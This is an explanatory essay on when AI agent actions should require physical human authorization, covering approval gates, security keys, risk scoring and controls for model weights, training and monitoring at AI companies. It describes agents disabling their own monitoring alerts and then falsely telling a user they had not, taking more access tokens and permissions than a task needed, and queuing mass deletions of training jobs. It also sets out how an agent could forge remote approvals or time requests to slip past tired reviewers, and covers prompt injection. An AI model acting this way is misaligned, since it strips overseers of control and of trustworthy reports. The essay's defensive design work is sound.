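# Which actions by an AI agent should require physical human presence to authorize

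## What a physical authorization proves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a command shell, a browser or a payment service. A physical authorization is permission that a person gives for one of the agent's actions through a bodily act, such as touching a device, pressing a button or coming to a particular room. Banks, armies and the operators of the internet's naming system have long required similar acts before anyone can open a vault or sign with a master key. Agents now move money, change production systems and do research at AI companies, and whoever runs them has to decide which of those actions should require physical authorization. That decision depends on what the physical act is evidence of, which is less than the word "approved" suggests.

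### How an agent acts, and where a gate stops it

An AI agent is built around a language model, which only writes text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop through which that text takes effect. The model receives descriptions of the tools it may use and writes a call to one of them, such as a payment service, with an amount and an account number. A surrounding program executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. One survey cited in the review counted 177,436 tools in public repositories, all created in the sixteen months to February 2026, and a growing share act on the world instead of reading from it.

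An approval gate operates after the agent writes a call and before the program runs it. If the call is of a kind that needs permission, the program holds it, sends an approver a request, and runs or drops the call according to the answer. The approver may be a fixed rule, a second AI model or a person. Checking the agent's password is not a substitute, because a valid password establishes which agent made the request but not whether that agent may make a particular payment for a particular user.

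Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 commercial agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 let the user approve or reject individual operations while the agent works. The count doesn't show how many customers keep this feature on. The paper's argument for human approval is stronger than the count. A user who types "fix this bug" has not said whether the agent may touch the live database, and a second model checking the agent's actions cannot infer that preference from the request. An attack that deceives the first model may also deceive the second.

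The usual trick is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads lead it away from what its user asked. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read an email inbox can encounter hostile instructions there, since any stranger can send a message to it. Security engineers have long called the result a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

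### Why a touch is better evidence than a click

A remote approval is one that a person gives through ordinary software, such as a click in a chat window or a code from an email. It is reliable only if that person alone can click there or read that mail. An agent that works in its user's browser, mailbox and terminal can do both, so it can type "yes" in the chat window or open the email and enter the six-digit code. An agent with no hostile intent may still do this if it is trying to finish a task, finds the code in a mailbox it already manages, and treats entering it as the next step.

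A simple test of an existing gate is to list everything the user could do from the laptop without reaching for another object. An agent with the same access can do all of it, so an approval that requires nothing more is no evidence that a person was involved. Moving the approval to a separate account or phone helps a good deal, even without special hardware, but this separation tends to weaken over time because people mirror their text messages to their laptops and stay logged in to their accounts.

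Physical presence is evidence that a human body acted at a particular device or place. The simplest tool for producing this evidence is a security key, a small hardware device that signs a challenge (a fresh random number from the service) when someone touches it. The device never reveals its secret key. Software on the laptop can request signatures repeatedly, but the device won't produce one until someone touches the sensor.

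To get past a touch requirement, an agent must compromise the key or get a person to touch it. The second is easier. The agent can ask the owner to touch the key and give a plausible reason, or it can time its request for when the owner expects to touch the key for something else.

The touch also protects an action only if the bank or server that carries it out refuses to proceed without the signature. If the check runs in the agent's own program, on a machine where the agent can edit files, the agent can delete it. Buying the keys is easy, and in practice most of the work is finding every way to carry out the action and blocking those that don't require the signature.

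### Five claims in one "approved"

When a log records an action as approved, a reader tends to take in five separate claims:

1. A human body acted.
2. It was the body of a particular, authorized person.
3. That person saw the actual action, with the details that matter.
4. The person understood it.
5. The person was free to refuse.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A colleague may borrow a key. A manager may read every digit of an account number without knowing that the account belongs to a thief. A junior employee may understand what is wrong with a payment and approve it anyway because the director who wants it paid is standing at the desk.

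Suppose an agent in an accounts department asks to pay a $400,000 invoice, and that it can use the approver's laptop and mailbox but cannot access their phone. The table shows which claims each of five common kinds of approval would support in this case. The ratings are judgements and were not measured.

| Approval | A body acted | The right person | Saw the actual payment | Understood it | Free to refuse |
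|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | No | No, only a logged-in account | No | No | No |
| Emailed code | No | No, only access to the mailbox | No, even if the email names the payment | No | No |
| Touched security key | Yes | Partly: whoever holds the key | No, the key has no screen | No | No |
| Fingerprint on a phone with a clear display | Yes | Yes, if no one else's finger is enrolled | Largely: payee, amount and account were on the screen | No | No |
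| Two people in a room | Yes | Yes, if they know each other or check identity | Only if they read from something the agent did not write | Partly: each can question the other | Partly: weak if one is the other's boss |

The phone does well on the third claim only if it has a trusted display and the approval has action binding. A trusted display is a screen on which the agent cannot alter or imitate what the approver reads. Action binding ties the approval to the exact action and its details, so that nobody can use it for a different one. Without binding, a fingerprint given for a $400 lunch bill could release the $400,000. Without a trusted display, the approver may commit to a different payment from the one on the screen. People who sell and write about these checks have begun to ask for presence and binding together. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that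 biometric checks for agents must establish human presence and link deliberate approval to specific actions.

The last two columns are almost empty, and better devices will not fill them. A fingerprint sensor gives the same reading whether or not the approver has studied the invoice, and whether or not they are being threatened. The limited evidence of understanding comes from procedures, such as asking the approver to find the purchase order and say what the company bought. Evidence that they acted freely comes from giving them a way to refuse that anyone pressuring them cannot see or punish.

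### Devices, groups and places

There are three kinds of physical check. The most common is possession of a device, which grew out of the login tokens that employers and banks issued because passwords kept getting stolen. Software can imitate a security key's replies, so a system that relies on a device must verify that the device is real. Manufacturers provide attestation for this purpose, which is signed evidence showing that a cryptographic key was made inside a genuine device and what rules govern its use.

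The practice of requiring several people to agree comes from the custody of nuclear weapons. Under the military's two-person rule, no one may do a task alone, and each of the two people must be able to notice an error or misuse by the other. Computing uses a similar but looser rule called k-of-n, under which any k of n named keyholders can authorize an action, such as 3 of 7. A keyholder is a person who holds a token, key share or credential without which the action cannot go ahead. Unlike the two-person rule, k-of-n doesn't require keyholders to be able to watch each other, so three keyholders who each touch a device at home satisfy a 3-of-7 rule.

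Requiring attendance at a place comes from the practice of notarizing documents and signing them before witnesses. Its main form in computing is the key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded meeting where several people together create or use a secret key. The key usually sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that stores the key and uses it only under set conditions. Key ceremonies are expensive because they combine all three families, so organizations hold few of them.

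### The security chip had the problem first

Computer makers faced a similar question about malware two decades ago. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores secret keys and records which software the machine has started. Whoever controls the chip controls much of the machine's security, so its designers wanted to prevent software alone from taking it over.

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the chip's standard, describes commands that require an operator to be at the machine and use physical controls in its *TCG Specification Architecture Overview*. The overview lists six settings that govern whether the chip is on and who may own it. An existing owner can enable the chip remotely through one of these settings, but changing the other five requires someone at the machine. The designers required a person only for the few changes that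 decide who controls the chip, and left everyday use to software.

At first, people proved they were present by working through the setup menus that appear before the operating system loads. Ke explains in *Is anyone out there?*, a post from the Microsoft team behind BitLocker disk encryption, that this kept malware out but also stopped many legitimate users, because the menus differed between computer models. The industry then agreed on a simpler method, which Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Physical Presence Interface Specification FAQ* (2007) describes. The operating system records the requested change. At the next restart, before the operating system is running, a prompt appears and the person can confirm the change with a single key press. This is effectively an approval gate, because the software that requested the change does not control the screen when the person confirms it.

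The term "physical presence" has broadened since then. On some servers it still requires a physical act. Lenovo's *Assert Physical Presence* tells administrators to open the machine and set a jumper, a small connector on the system board. On other machines, software can signal presence. The manual for IBM's *tpm_present Command* lists one option that allows software commands to signal that an administrator is physically present, another that allows hardware signals to do so, and a third that makes the choice permanent. In the second generation of these chips, the term covers any signal outside the normal authorization, and nobody has to be near the machine. Ke adds that large companies can buy computers with the chip already turned on, so that nobody has to visit each desk.

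Each of these exceptions had sensible reasons, since nobody wants to send a technician to ten thousand laptops. But they allow a system to report "physical presence: yes" when no person was there, and the same thing can happen to checks on AI agents, which are already coming to market. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reported in October that the company Token had introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. A month earlier, *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) described a proposed standard that binds a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action. The binding is welcome, but the presence is still only the provider's assertion, so a buyer should ask what physically has to happen before the provider makes it and whether any software command can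 produce the same message.

### Two kinds of harm

Ke wrote that malware hidden in a video of a dancing baby could not turn on the chip, adding in brackets "unless, of course, you permit them to do so". Harm from actions nobody approved calls for different defences than harm from actions that a person approved because of deception, haste or pressure.

Requiring physical presence works well against an agent that acts without approval. If the bank requires a signature from a security key, it will reject a $400,000 transfer that the agent tries to send on its own. When the agent does ask for approval, the protection depends on the approver's judgment. Suppose a thief sends the company a copy of a real supplier's invoice with a different bank account on it, and the agent requests approval to pay it. The approver's phone shows the supplier's real name, the correct amount and the thief's account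 number. The approver doesn't know the supplier's account number by heart and approves the payment with a fingerprint. The money goes to the thief even though every device worked as designed.

A little arithmetic shows how the two add up. Say that agents attempt *U* harmful actions without asking, and that a share *b* of these find a way round the gate. Say that they submit another *A* harmful actions for approval, to a reviewer whose catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, is *c*. The number of harmful actions that go through is then

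*U* × *b* + *A* × (1 − *c*).

With 100 attempts of each kind, a gate that 2% of attempts evade and a catch rate of 70%, the total is 2 + 30 = 32 actions. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to other values. Better hardware and enforcement lower *b*, and perfecting them in this example would prevent 2 of the 32 actions. The other 30 depend on *c*, which a stronger key does not improve by itself.

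The two quantities also affect each other. An attacker who finds that unapproved actions fail will try to get approvals instead, so a gate that works moves attempts from *U* to *A*. If the organization responds by sending more actions to the gate, it may lower *c* through approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they receive more approval requests. Wang and colleagues describe a single coding task that can set off dozens of prompts and turn users into "OK-button machines".

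People commonly avoid the prompts with a standing grant, which is one approval that covers many future actions of the same kind. This doesn't fit neatly under either of the two harms. If the accounts manager touched a key once to allow all payments to existing suppliers, they did in a sense approve the $400,000 payment, but nobody ever looked at it.

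## How to decide whether an action needs a person present

If an organization never requires a touch, its agents can approve their own actions, but requiring one for every action will wear out its approvers. To decide when to require one, the organization can list the effects an agent can have, score each effect on six criteria, and assign it one of five levels of approval. This procedure rests on judgement, although published schemes and a few experiments support parts of it.

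### List effects, not tools

An effect is a change in the world, such as money leaving an account, and one tool can have many effects. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent with broad permission to write files so that it can install security patches. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both, because the same permission covers both. A list of this agent's tools would include "install software" but omit "delete the record of an intrusion", an effect that deserves a much stricter level.

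The list should start from the agent's credentials and include everything that a hostile person holding them could spend, send, change or destroy. The details of a call matter as much as the tool it uses. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts an office agent's calls into four risk tiers, and a narrow read and a bulk export can fall into different tiers even when they use the same tool. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading, may still run a function that changes data. If several agents work together, the list has to cover them as a group, because sub-agents can jointly complete an action that none of them could take alone (*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, 2026).

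### Score each effect

Six questions separate the effects that need a person from those that don't:

1. Can someone undo it, and how fast?
2. How large is the worst harm?
3. Does it change the checks themselves, such as permissions, logs, monitors or the list of approvers?
4. How often does it occur?
5. How much time is there to decide?
6. Can a person judge it from what a screen can show?

Waghmare and Sufi call a change restorable if it meets three conditions: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the change can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An email to a customer fails the last condition once the customer reads it, even if the sender can delete it. People disagree about reversibility. When Sufi used suggestions from an AI assistant to review 148 tools, the ratings matched the project's draft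 for only 75 and were stricter for 67. Writing the recovery route beside the score, with the name of the person who would carry it out and the time it would take, helps a colleague dispute the score.

The worst harm an agent could cause depends on what its credentials allow, not on what it usually does. An agent that normally pays $200 invoices from an account holding $3 million can send all $3 million, unless the bank enforces a lower limit.

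An action that changes the checks needs its own score because it may do no direct harm. Adding a name to the approver list does no harm in itself and takes a second to reverse, but whoever controls the new name can then approve everything else. The change can therefore lead to as much harm as the worst action the check was guarding. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* grades twelve classes of action. It marks changes to permissions as "risk-amplifying" and gives a similar mark to creating sub-agents or giving them credentials.

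How often an action occurs determines whether people can keep up with authorizing it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions daily, and a hundred such agents would take 800. The figure is rough because Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls and the company could not see what happened downstream. The paper's example of an irreversible action was an email to a customer, which shows why irreversibility alone is a poor reason to require a person to be present.

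The last two questions are whether the approver has time to respond and whether they can tell what they are approving. If a decision must come within ten seconds, nobody has time to walk to a key. If the action is a 40,000-line change to a program and the screen shows just its title, the approver can confirm only that they were present.

### Assign a level

The scores lead to one of five levels.

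| Level | When it fits |
|---|---|
| No approval | Someone can undo the effect quickly and the worst harm is trivial |
| Automated check | A fixed rule can separate good requests from bad ones, such as a payee on a list and an amount under a limit |
| Remote approval | The request needs human judgement, but the organization could tolerate an approval that the agent forged |
| One person present | A forged approval would do serious or lasting harm |
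| Two or more people present | One approver's mistake, dishonesty or fear would do harm on the same scale, or the action changes the checks that guard such harm |

The important choice is between remote approval and requiring one person to be present, because a remote approval may have come from the agent itself. A team deciding between the two can ask what would happen if the agent approved its own request. If the result would be only a brief inconvenience, remote approval is enough.

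A high frequency usually means that the effect is too broad, so the team should split off the harmless cases and let a rule handle them rather than choose a lower level. The rule should be ordinary code. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against leaving the classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent.

Some actions should be unavailable to the agent at every level, either because the harm would be irreversible and larger than the organization could bear, or because no approver could tell a good request from a bad one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detecting or reversing such harms is not enough, and proposes either denying the agent the permission or using a separate process that has its own authorization and involves no agents. For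 example, the agent might draft the request, and an employee would carry it out in a system that the agent cannot access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further and advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, though many companies already use them for more than that.

### Published schemes and working habits

Several published schemes sort actions in a similar way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another, which is typical of designs for consumer products.

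| Scheme | Proceeds without approval | Middle tiers | Strictest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Reading | Low-risk changes need one reviewer | Payments, deletions and outside messages need stricter approval, by one reviewer, several, or a separate channel |
| Surapani and colleagues | Low-risk reading, with a log | A server checks medium-risk operations | Outside messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments need the owner's fresh approval |
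| Waghmare and Sufi | Actions with no effect, and restorable changes followed by a notice | Changes with a known repair cost need approval or a budget; changes that are hard to recover need approval each time | The agent never takes irreversible actions on its own authority |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Searching and reading | The user gets a notice of medium-risk actions | High-risk, irreversible or costly actions wait for the user |

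The four schemes differ most on small changes. AWS's baseline would require a reviewer for every low-risk change, which for an agent that edits hundreds of files a day would produce the fatigue that AWS warns about. Waghmare and Sufi let the agent make a restorable change and report it afterwards, which seems the better default if the restore works. None of the four specifies a physical act. AWS comes closest with approval through a separate channel, but a company could meet the strictest tier of any of these schemes with a click that its agent could make.

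All four also let an agent read without approval, but reading can leak a secret, because an agent can write the secret into the address of a web page it fetches. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A gate that stopped only changes would have paused 18 of the 29 attacks for approval. A gate that also stopped calls capable of sending data out, once the agent had read something, would have paused all 29 and added nine approval requests to the 1,895 in the harmless runs. Nobody answered the requests in the replay, so it measures which actions would have reached an approver, not how many attacks would have failed.

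Practitioners use many of the same criteria. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and about four in five were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly bounded access. When an action involved deletion, 69.2% were less willing to allow it. Many also had absolute limits, with 61.7% saying they would never give an agent sensitive data and 56.1% saying they would never give it full administrator rights. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

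Two of the survey's results should change how a team applies the criteria. First, 67.3% of respondents were less willing to approve a request that did not fit the task, which no score fixed in advance can capture. An automated check can partly compensate by sending a request up one level when the action falls outside the job the user described. Second, a fifth of respondents approved requests by default and a third had become less careful over time, so a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating such a run as a preference, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that a system could adjust its own thresholds by learning to approve whatever its user always approves. For anything above the remote level, a person should change the threshold deliberately.

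### A cost test for close calls

When the scores leave a choice between presence and no human check, rough arithmetic can help. Require presence when

*L* × (*q*₁ × *s* + *q*₂ × *d*) > *c*.

*L* is the loss if the harmful action goes through. *q*₁ is the chance that a request carries an approval no person gave, and *s* is the share of those requests that a presence check stops. *q*₂ is the chance that a harmful request reaches a real approver, and *d* is the chance that the approver catches it. The left side is the average loss the check prevents per request. On the right, *c* is the cost of staff time and delay per request.

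Every input in the following two cases is an assumption. The first case is exporting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The second is deleting a database that engineers use for testing.

| | Exporting model weights | Deleting a test database |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | $100 million | $2,000 |
| *q*₁ and *q*₂ | 1 in 100,000 each | 1 in 1,000 each |
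| *s* | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *d* | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss prevented per request | $1,250 | $2.50 |
| *c* (staff time only) | about $150 | about $10 |
| Require presence? | Yes | No |

For the weights, $950 of the benefit comes from stopping false approvals and $300 from the approver's judgement. Presence would still be worth its cost if both chances were as low as 1 in 800,000. For the test database, presence would be worth its cost only if both chances exceeded 1 in 250 or the loss exceeded $8,000. The loss could be higher than it looks. If the "test" database turns out to hold the only copy of customer records worth $2 million, the same calculation gives a benefit of $2,500 per request. An automated check that the database is a test copy would be more useful than an approver who assumes it is.

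The formula counts everything the approver catches as a benefit of presence. If someone would have reviewed the request remotely anyway, only the improvement in the catch rate is due to presence, and that may be zero. The $950 alone is still enough for the export to pass.

### Where the test fails

Nobody knows *q*₁ or *q*₂ for rare events. If 1,000 requests have passed without trouble, the true chance of trouble could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean requests). Showing that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean requests, and no company exports its weights that often. It is more useful to calculate, as above, the chance at which requiring presence becomes worthwhile, and then ask whether anyone would confidently bet that the true chance is lower.

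Guesses about risk should also lean towards caution, because an organization is less likely to notice when it underestimates risk than when it overestimates it. In a simulation in Mohammadi's *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), a system that estimated each action's risk at half its true value exceeded its overall loss limit in 32% of runs, with no sign of a problem in its records. Estimating risk at four times its true value blocked nearly all the work, which any manager would notice. Even without good absolute figures, a team can usually agree on which actions are riskier than others. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) makes this point about its own risk weights, whose ranking can be meaningful even though their values are arbitrary.

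The test also fails for catastrophic losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million averages out to a cost of $100. That figure is reasonable for an insurer with a million such risks, but useless to a company that the loss would bankrupt. *L* counts only the company's own loss, so it leaves out harm to everyone else. If the worst case includes deaths or the end of the organization, the action belongs at the top level, or the agent should be unable to take it at all, however small the expected loss.

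The test also relies on harmful requests arriving at random, but an agent working against its overseers can choose when to send them. It can wait until the careful approver is on holiday, or send its request at the end of a long shift among twenty that look the same. An average catch rate of 0.3 is then no guide, because the approver may catch nothing. A sensible precaution is to repeat the calculation with *d* set to zero. The weights export still passes, but many actions that rely on a reviewer's vigilance will not.

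### Small actions that add up

Every method so far scores one action at a time, so a series of actions can get around it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day in total. Three purchases of $90 each pass the first rule, but together they come to $270 and break the second. This can happen without an attacker, and a check that evaluates each purchase separately cannot detect it.

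In Mohammadi's simulation, fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company was willing to put $250,000 at risk. When a price alert prompted them all to buy, checks on individual orders approved everything. The company's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it intended, and 48 times with a thousand agents. A shared running total, which set aside the likely loss before each order went out, kept every run within the limit. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces got all of it past the individual checks but only $459,000 past the shared total. Halting the agents after losses appeared worked much less well, because they had already placed the orders.

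Any effect that an agent can repeat therefore needs a cumulative limit, counted across all the agents that can cause it and checked when each action is committed. An automated check is enough until the limit is reached, when a person comes to the device and decides whether to allow more. Mohammadi recommends recording that extra amount as a separate exception instead of raising the limit, and restricting how often anyone can grant one. A cumulative limit loses some business, since the shared total let through only 14% of the orders in the simulated rush. A hostile agent can also use up the allowance to block honest work, although this draws attention to the agent.

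Information is harder to count than money. An agent allowed to look up one customer at a time can eventually copy the whole customer list. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements and found that limits on the cumulative use of information were the least developed. No family offered more than partial coverage.

### Stopping and restarting

Anyone on duty, and any automatic monitor, should be able to pause an agent, cancel its credentials or lower its limits without in-person authorization. Stopping an agent by mistake wastes some hours of work, but delaying a necessary stop lets it continue doing harm. For example, if an agent is paying a false $50,000 invoice every ten minutes, an hour spent finding a second keyholder costs $300,000.

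Schemes that score actions only by reversibility can delay protective ones. Waghmare and Sufi class changes to access, credentials and availability as hard to recover from, and require approval each time. Under that policy, a monitoring agent would have to wait for permission to cancel a stolen password. A scheme also has to make it easy to remove power from an agent and hard to add it. Switching off a monitor counts as adding power because it removes a check on the agents being watched. Where an abrupt halt is dangerous, as with a moving machine, engineers should prepare a safe stopping sequence that anyone can trigger.

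Restarting an agent can wait, and the level of authorization it needs depends on why the agent stopped. Software can restart it after an ordinary crash. If it was stopped on suspicion, at least one person should be present for the restart, so that the agent cannot reverse the stop itself. The agent should also restart with fresh permissions, because approvals it collected before a suspicious stop should not be trusted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that systems which check permissions only at start-up let an attacker exploit an old "allow" decision.

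### Reversible only in theory

A team that undoes file edits every day will soon discover if its undo is broken, but a team that moves its main database once every three years may have a recovery plan that nobody has ever run. If the move is counted as reversible because that plan exists, its score will be too low.

Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo procedures and found that even simple ones can appear to succeed while destroying something. When an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files. Removing a table that the agent had added to a database made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also destroyed a row that someone had added since. Undoing a saved change in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, restored the files but lost the record of a merge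 in progress. The researchers chose these small tests to probe particular claims, so the results don't give a failure rate for real systems.

A rare action should be scored as reversible only after someone has rehearsed undoing it. They should restore a realistic copy of the system, using the permissions they would have in a real incident, after other people have kept working in it for as long as it would take to notice the mistake. If the restore takes nine hours and the business can survive only two without the system, the action counts as irreversible.

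## Actions inside an AI company

Agents at an AI company may have access to the weights of the models they run on, the programs that train the next model and the monitors that watch their work. The table applies the six questions and five levels to the actions that matter most there. The verdicts are judgements, and several split an action so that routine cases need only an automated check.

| Action | Automated check | One person present | Two people present |
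|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights out of their secure store | Never | Never | Every copy |
| Starting a training run | Runs within a shared budget | Runs above the budget | See next row |
| Changing what a model is trained to value | Experiments on models nobody will use | Never | Any model the company will use or release |
| Changing monitoring or logs | Adding an alert or a log | Muting one alert for an hour while the log keeps recording | Removing or narrowing a monitor, or deleting logs |
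| Widening permissions or creating credentials | Short-lived credentials that open nothing new | Wider access for a named task | Access to weights, monitors or the list of approvers |
| Releasing a model | Never | Adding a released model to another product | First use by staff or customers, or publishing the weights |
| Buying or moving computing power | Within a shared limit | Above the limit | Taking it away from monitors |
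| Starting further agents | Within a shared cap | Raising the cap | Starting any that the monitors do not cover |

### Copying model weights

Once a copy of a model's weights has left the company, the company can't get it back or monitor its use. Legitimate exports are rare and seldom urgent. A screen can also show which model is leaving and where it is going, the two details that matter most.

Anthropic already requires two people for access to model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets a second party's authorization at the time of the request, for access that expires after a limited period. Anthropic had announced the plan in October 2024, aiming to end persistent access to weights. It has since rewritten the policy behind these measures, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible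 Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. In its October 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as before but leaves itself free to change the tools.

This control has two weaknesses against an agent. Anthropic specifies a physical key for the employee who requests access but not for the second party, who could approve remotely. The permission also lasts for a period, during which an agent on the employee's laptop could make a copy nobody discussed. A company that wants to control copying should require a new signature from both people for each copy, specifying the model and the destination.

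Anthropic also left "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its 2025 standard, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. An agent that works on those systems has the same kind of access, so meeting the standard is little evidence that the company could stop such an agent.

Limiting how fast data can leave is a better defence than requiring human presence against an agent that never asks for authorization. Copying out one terabyte of model weights would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second, but about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic had a preliminary limit of this kind in 2025 and expected to tighten it.

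Much of the vocabulary for such protections comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report from Irregular, a co-author's company, lists 38 ways to attack weights and describes five security levels, matched to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. A year later, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach the highest level.

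*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is a draft of what that level would involve. It would require two authorized people for operations on weights, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Two people would also have to be present at all times in the zones that house the systems. AI models would run experiments outside the enclaves that hold the weights. Any transfer too large for an enclave's narrow outgoing connection would travel on an encrypted drive, so a large copy could leave only if somebody carried it. Current or former security chiefs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft is a plan for 2028 or 2029 and leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions.

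These controls don't protect ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques behind a model, which a thief can learn from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Nobody can physically authorize every sentence an agent writes, so an agent that has read the company's most valuable methods should have no open channel to the outside.

### Training runs and what a model learns to value

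A large training run may be very expensive, but the company can delete the resulting model before anyone uses it, so one person is enough to authorize the spending. The approval screen can show the budget, the data and the purpose. Small runs happen too often for a person to authorize each one, so they should draw on a shared budget.

Company leaders already make some of these decisions themselves. Alex Heath, a journalist quoted by the blogger thezvi, reported that OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and held back a larger run while it built new safeguards. If an agent could start a large run on its own authority, it could undo a pause like that.

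Pausing a run should stay easy, but mass deletion of jobs without a saved copy should require a person to be present. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of programs that run together). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. If the stop command saves each job's state first, a company can require a person's presence for mass deletions and still let anyone stop an agent.

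A change to what a model is trained to value is much harder to judge. It may be one line in the program that scores the model's answers, or a few examples among millions. Two people can read and approve the scoring program and a written description of the intended behaviour, then sign a digest of those files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The training system can then compute the digest itself and start only if it matches the signed one.

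People cannot read all of the millions of training examples. Anthropic checked a representative sample of its training data and rewards against its published document on how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and the company stopped running it routinely. The result is reassuring about common mistakes but is weak evidence against tampering. If someone had altered 100 examples out of 10 million, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a one in ten chance of containing any of them.

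### Monitoring and logs

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents weakened the systems meant to catch their misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. A second agent, asked to migrate a program to match a reference version, removed the program's connection to the monitor and then told the user that it had not done so.

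Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

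In both incidents the change to monitoring was a side effect of an ordinary coding task, so a gate triggered only by explicit requests to switch off monitoring would probably have stopped neither. For the two-person rule to work here, the company has to keep monitor settings where agents cannot change them. The system that launches software should not start any program without a working connection to the monitor, and an alarm should go off if the monitor stops reporting. The second agent's false denial is also a reason to give approvers a comparison of the old and new settings from a source other than the agent.

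Engineers adjust alerts constantly, and two people cannot meet for each adjustment. Adding an alert can be approved by an automated check. If a faulty alert fires every minute at three in the morning, the engineer on duty should be able to mute it with one touch, provided that the log keeps recording and the alert turns back on automatically after an hour.

Even an intact monitor may flag an action too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on its models, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. The guide also tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

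### Permissions and credentials

In another incident Anthropic reported, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check detected that the role did not match the request. A tired approver who saw the words "billing access" might well have approved it.

Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI have collected more access than they needed. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as saying that, during internal use, its model Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which let software log in. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes an OpenAI agent that started a second coding session with elevated permissions it did not need.

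Modern software creates short-lived credentials constantly, so requiring a person to touch a device for each one would be impractical. An automated check is enough when the new credential gives the agent no additional access and expires within the hour. If the task needs broader or longer access, one person should come to the device and see a list of what the credential gives access to. Access to model weights, monitors or the approver list should require two people, because an agent that has it can bypass the other controls.

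### Releasing a model

Two people should have to attend the last step of a model release and sign for it in person. A company cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. If it offers the model through its own servers, it can withdraw the model but not the answers already given. Releases are rare and take weeks to prepare, so attending adds little time, and requiring the signatures prevents an agent with access to the launch system from releasing a model early. The same rule should cover the first use of a model by the company's own staff, since a model inside the company may work on code and credentials that no customer can reach.

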